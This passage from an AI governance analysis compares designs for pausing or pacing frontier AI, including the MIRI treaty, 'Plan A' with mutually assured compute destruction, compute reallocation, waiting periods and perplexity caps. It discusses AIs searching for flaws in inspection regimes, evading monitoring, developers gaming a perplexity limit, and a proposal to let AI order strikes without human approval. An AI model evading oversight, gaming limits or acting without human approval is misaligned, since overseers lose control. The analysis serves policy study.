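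Slowing down would also give American labs time to protect their secrets. Parrack thinks their lead is largely an illusion without that protection. Gan's model supports this point, since halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months.

But with Parrack's figures, Gan's agreement looks less stable. If American research is 1.9 times as fast, Chinese research runs at about 53 percent of the American pace, not the 13 percent that Gan infers. Gan also tried followers whose research ran at 42 and 71 percent of the leader's pace and who relied correspondingly less on diffusion. At 42 percent, the follower caught up in 7.6 months, and the agreement could last only until month 2.5. At 71 percent, the follower caught up in 6.0 months, and the agreement could never start. An advantage large enough to let the leader slow down unilaterally may therefore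 be too small to keep a joint pause stable for long.

China could also narrow the gap by pooling its chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects it to concentrate them in very large clusters so that at least one lab can nearly match the Americans. If the US has nine times China's compute but its leading lab has only a fifth of the American total, that lab has 1.8 times as much as a single pooled Chinese project, and its research is only about a third faster. RAND points out that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. A breakout needs only one very good model, and a shortage of chips would hinder China less in building one than in serving customers and trying out many approaches.

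When compute is unequal, the leader has less reason to panic about a rival's breakout, but the follower has more to fear from the leader's. If the US had nine times China's compute, a secret American project using a ninth of the country's chips would have as much compute as all of China. The follower may not want to join a pause at all. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the US must therefore be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual one. Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times (Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*) already see American talk of a slowdown as a way to contain China.

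Plan A would address that objection by letting China catch up. According to Forethought's critique of the plan, the American share of world compute would fall from 80 to 35 percent by 2040, while China's would rise from 8 to 20 percent. New algorithms would be public. In Gan's terms, the rivals would become much more alike during the pause, so their response windows would shrink faster than they would from compute growth alone.

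### Pressure at home and a growing number of parties

A government also has to keep its own companies committed to the pause. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reports that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, around 2 percent of the country's economic output. Much of that money is a bet on better models. If a pause lasted several years, investors would own more and more computing capacity that they could profitably use for research if the rules allowed it.

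How hard companies pushed to restart would depend on what else they could do with their chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes moving compute from capability research to serving customers and safety work, so that it isn't wasted. Companies would then lose less by complying with a pause, though they could move the chips back to research within weeks.

Leading companies would have a further reason to want the pause to end. Smaller competitors could keep improving until they reached the leaders' capped level, and each one that caught up would reduce the leaders' earnings from existing models. The leaders would also have plenty of money for lobbying. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and Lifland and colleagues expect AI companies to press safety assessors to understate risks.

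Competition with China gives these companies a respectable argument against a pause. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that a moratorium would cost the US its competitive edge, according to Qi. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and later resume from a worse position, but is more open to controlling the pace. In a poll quoted by josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, however, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent too slowly. A long pause might weaken public support for slowing AI, because people would see fewer alarming new models.

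More parties would also become able to break out. The compute needed to reach a frozen frontier doesn't rise, and it falls if algorithms improve. If everyone's compute doubles every six months, a company or country that starts the pause with a sixteenth of the leader's compute will have as much after two years as the leader had at the start. Forethought expects more and more companies and countries to reach this position during the 2030s. Under Plan A, countries other than the US and China would own 45 percent of the world's compute by 2040, up from 12 percent.

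More parties mean more chances that one will cheat. If each independently had a 5 percent chance of breaking out in a given year, the chance of at least one breakout would be just under 10 percent with two parties and 40 percent with ten. But their decisions wouldn't be independent, because, as Forethought points out, a country that fears another's breakout is tempted to go first. That fear would be strongest if an intelligence explosion took only weeks or days, as Davidson estimates for a late breakdown of Plan A. Inspectors working on Gan's timescale of months would then probably find out only after it was over.

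## Pauses and caps designed to limit the build-up

A pause becomes harder to maintain when chips pile up while AI capability stands still. Governments could limit the number of new chips, or allow more chips but make them easy to destroy. They could also move compute away from research, or slow developers in steps small enough that there is never much to catch up on. Researchers and AI companies have proposed versions of all of these since late 2025. In general, the designs that delay AI the most also leave developers the most to catch up on if the rules suddenly end.

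### Restricting training, research and chips together

The strictest detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that could last for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require inspectors from both countries to approve any run above 10^22. Developers could give existing models up to 10^23 operations of further training. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s at a declared site, where inspectors could check its use. A run of 10^24 operations would take about two years on 16 H100s, so breaking the ban with undeclared chips would be hard.

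The treaty would let any factory that inspectors can monitor keep making AI chips, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared site. The treaty would also let its Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, limit yearly output. Such a limit would allow owners to replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but prevent a stockpile that would shorten the time needed for a breakout. The council acts by consensus, so either country could block a limit, and without a limit the hardware overhang would keep growing.

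If factories kept making chips at their old rate and 10 percent of the stock failed each year, as in the earlier calculation, the stock would be 4.9 times as large after ten years. With a research elasticity of one half, research would restart 2.2 times as fast as it would have with the original stock. If the council allowed only replacement chips, the stock would not grow and research would restart no faster.

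The treaty also restricts research into better chips and more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues argue that limits on training would fail without these restrictions, because the compute needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. To keep the same protection, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit to less than one H100 after three years, and eventually monitor home computers.

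Destroying the chips and closing the factories would make a breakout slower. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this option because they think inspectors can track chips, and because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. The treaty would still deny people the benefits of better models, end the United States' lead and expose some secrets to inspectors.

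The treaty has no end date. Countries might lift the restrictions once researchers had solved alignment problems reliably for years and agreed on methods for making superintelligence safe. Another possible condition for lifting them is a cautious, internationally monitored AI project. If that project were the only one allowed to resume frontier development, companies could not all rush to use the accumulated chips.

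The draft is already out of date in one respect. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to advance AI research much while serving users. They warned that once models could do much of that research on their own, an agreement would need more invasive controls on how people used them. METR now attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, so a treaty signed today would probably need some of those controls.

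### Letting compute grow under threat of destruction

Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), takes the opposite approach to hardware. In it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

Plan A relies on growing compute to improve models, partly because chips are easier to monitor than ideas. Extra compute also lets developers use safer but less efficient methods. For example, they could run very large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones that reason in internal numbers ("neuralese"). People can check the text for signs of dangerous plans.

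To protect against a breakout, Plan A has each country put its new data centres where its rival can destroy them. American chips would go to Mongolia, close to China, and Chinese chips to Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep working. If China caught the United States cheating, it could stop the messages and destroy the data centres. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

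In Forethought's critique, Davidson doubts the threat would work. China would have to detect a violation before an intelligence explosion was over, and by 2040 it could have less than a day to do so. A government could direct millions of expert-level AIs to search for flaws in the inspection system. It could also keep copying its newest models and algorithms to a safe place, so it would still be ahead after losing its data centres. Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse to search for such flaws, but people trying to strengthen the inspections would need to search for them too.

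Destroying the compute could also take too long. The cheating country might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism and send troops to defend its data centres. Keeping its armed forces away from the host country would help. But the plan gets harder to carry out once a third power can produce a fast intelligence explosion. If some of Europe's data centres were within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China, neither could destroy them all. In that case, the United States also could not stop Europe and China if they cheated together.

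Davidson worries most that leaders would choose not to destroy anything. Carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy, because the cheating country could quickly rebuild unless its chip factories and robot-run industry were destroyed too. It would also weaken China's position in a race. By 2040 China would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but if both countries lost everything outside their protected reserves, China would have only a tenth as much. The American threat against China is therefore more credible, since the United States would come out further ahead. A hesitant government could instead restart its own research and keep its data centres.

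Davidson's possible solution is to let highly reliable AI systems order the strike without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then cause an economic catastrophe.

Plan A accepts that a large stock of compute could leave the world worse off than no slowdown if the agreement failed and the data centres survived. It proposes building the sites so close to the rival that the owner would have no hope of defending them. The owner would destroy its own machines as it left, and both countries would fall back on the reserves. This partly answers the concern about speed, but an owner who expected the rival to hesitate would have no reason to destroy anything. Plan A puts the chance that the agreement collapses or badly weakens within ten years at about 50 percent, so the safeguard may well be needed.

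### Limiting hardware and improving software slowly

Davidson's alternative is to ban new compute and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the agreement failed, developers would have little more hardware than at the start, so research would restart much more slowly than after ten years of Plan A.

This alternative would give up some of Plan A's safety advantages. Without more compute, developers would have to move sooner to efficient models whose reasoning is hard to read. New algorithms could also leak to secret projects. Davidson would favour methods that need large amounts of compute and design them to run badly on the chips that such projects are likely to have.

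Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer but would start with software, because that choice is easier to reverse. If software proved too dangerous, governments could allow more chips. If they started with hardware and later found that they couldn't monitor it, they would have to persuade the owners to destroy very valuable machines.

The argument is weaker for a ban that lasts many years, because the chip industry would lose skills and suppliers. A limit that kept factories open to replace old chips, like the one the MIRI treaty permits, would preserve more of Davidson's option to change course.

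### Moving compute from research to customers

A government could also slow research without restricting chips or algorithms by requiring companies to use most of their compute for something else. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Companies would have to publish almost all code and results from the safety share. They would gain little by disguising capability research as safety work, because competitors could copy whatever they found.

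In November, Larsen and Dean proposed a simpler limit of 15 percent on capability research. In their example of reallocation, a company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute and raises the share for customers from 19 to 51 percent. The company logs every job on its chips and publishes a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to check.

Larsen and Dean think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. If this means 6 percent of the company's total compute, a company that reported 15 percent might be using 21 percent. With a research elasticity of one half, its research would go about 18 percent faster than the rule was meant to allow.

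They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Gan's model of a single lab gives a similar result. The table shows results from the model's equation for a lab that starts with 64 percent of its compute in capability research and would normally need 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to top-expert AI.

| Limit on capability research | Delay if it lasts until top-expert AI | Delay if it ends after a year | Rise in research speed when it ends |
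|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 9.1 months | 2.9 months | 2.1 times |
| 5 percent | 17.0 months | 3.9 months | 3.6 times |
| No research allowed | No arrival while it lasts | 5.2 months | From a standstill |

The middle columns show why chips that serve customers can still form an overhang. The lab keeps them installed and powered, and customer income helps it buy more. If a 15 percent limit ended after a year, the lab would be about 5.2 months behind its original schedule. It could then move the chips back to research within weeks and recover almost half of the delay before reaching top-expert AI.

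Regulators could make the switch slower by allowing only slow connections between chips, an option in the MIRI treaty. A company might then need about five months to install a training network, though it could resume small experiments and reinforcement learning sooner.

Larsen and Dean want their limit to be followed by Plan A or the MIRI treaty, which governments would prepare during the delay, because they expect a year's delay to be too short to prevent a catastrophe. If negotiations failed and the limit was repealed, much of the delay would be lost.

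Companies can give safety research more compute without taking it from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking compute from capability research with taking it from customers. Taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged and so creates no new overhang. In Gan's example, moving compute from customers to safety early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if AI is assumed to be less dangerous. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. These results assume that safety researchers can turn the extra compute into useful knowledge. If they mainly need more time to think or stronger institutions, slowing capability research would matter more.

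### Raising limits in steps

Leicht thinks a slower pace could avoid the bad restart that follows a pause, because companies would keep advancing, but only as fast as governments and society could manage. Leicht describes three ways to slow progress: direct limits on its speed, safety standards that developers must meet before continuing, and limits on inputs such as compute. Limits on inputs are the easiest to measure but also easy to evade, so Leicht would eventually combine all three.

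A slower pace avoids a large overhang only if the limit rises almost as fast as available inputs. Suppose the compute available for a training run grows fivefold a year, as it has recently, and a cap starts at the size of the largest existing run. The table shows how far the cap would fall behind after three years, and how long regulators would then need to close the gap if they raised the cap tenfold a year while compute kept growing.

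| Cap during the first three years | Overhang after three years | Time needed to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 125× | 7.0 years |
| Doubles each year | 16× | 4.0 years |
| Triples each year | 4.6× | 2.2 years |

A smooth exit from a fixed cap could therefore take more than twice as long as the cap lasted. The real overhang would probably be smaller, since companies would have less reason to expand their training budgets. If available compute only tripled each year, as the world's stock did in 2025, a cap that tripled each year would create no overhang.

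Another way to keep the gap small is to delay the use of each new model. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei proposes a shorter wait before a much stronger model can be used to help improve the next one, at first 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen.

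Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's forecasting model and find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The effect is small because research continues with the last permitted model, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

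Anthropic has committed to an experimental wait of 14 days. Gould and Bostock estimate that if companies used it throughout the rise to superintelligence, the delay would be 37 days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the commitment far too small. Even if AI needed six more generations and every wait delayed progress by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 84 days.

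Pausing one training run would achieve even less if other research continued. Lifland's model gives a median delay of only two or three days from a six-week pause in pretraining, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The company can keep improving its methods during the six weeks and then use them in the delayed run.

A short wait sets companies back only slightly, so they would have little ground to recover if the rule collapsed. They could immediately start using a withheld model for research, but under a 90-day wait that model would be at most 90 days old. A nine-month wait would create a larger gap. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that either rule would also need checks on compute, because a company could otherwise use the new model on unmonitored chips.

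### Limiting capability directly

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Pachocki had suggested that companies use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help set such limits, and agree not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

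Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity limit would also restrict what developers could achieve with better pretraining methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Tenobrus of METR, who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason but isn't sure it is the right measure for controlling the pace of AI progress.

Kaplan agrees that perplexity is useful for research but objects to basing a limit on it. Perplexity depends only on pretraining, so it doesn't measure what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit based on loss would have stopped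 GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily evade the limit by changing training to make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that acts against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

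Ivanov found that open models kept improving at a fixed perplexity, but about half as fast. If this were also true at the frontier, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Developers would also accumulate compute and pretraining methods that they couldn't fully use. If the agreement collapsed, they could combine these with what they had learned about reinforcement learning.

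Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last measure would help regulators most with an overhang, because they could use it to see if research was accelerating while perplexity stayed within the limit.

### How each design could end

| Design | What still accumulates | After a sudden collapse | After a planned exit |
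|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI treaty | Chips, unless the United States and China limit production | Research restarts with more chips but few new methods | Countries lift limits after safety conditions are met, perhaps through one monitored project |
| Plan A | Large amounts of compute, and banned algorithms | A very fast intelligence explosion, unless rivals destroy the compute | Countries continue in steps towards superintelligence around 2040 |
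| Hardware limit with slow software progress | Unused methods, some of which may leak | Research speeds up, but with little extra compute | Governments allow more chips if they can monitor them |
| Compute reallocation | Chips serving customers | Research speed at least doubles within weeks under a 15 percent limit | A longer-lasting agreement replaces the limit |
| Rising training cap | Compute beyond the cap | Training runs jump by the size of the gap | The cap rises until it meets the available compute |
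| Wait of 60 to 90 days | New models not yet used for research | A small jump as companies start using those models | Companies use each model for research when its wait ends |
| Perplexity limit | Compute and better pretraining methods | Much stronger pretrained models after the next large run | Companies move to the next limit once their monitoring is good enough |
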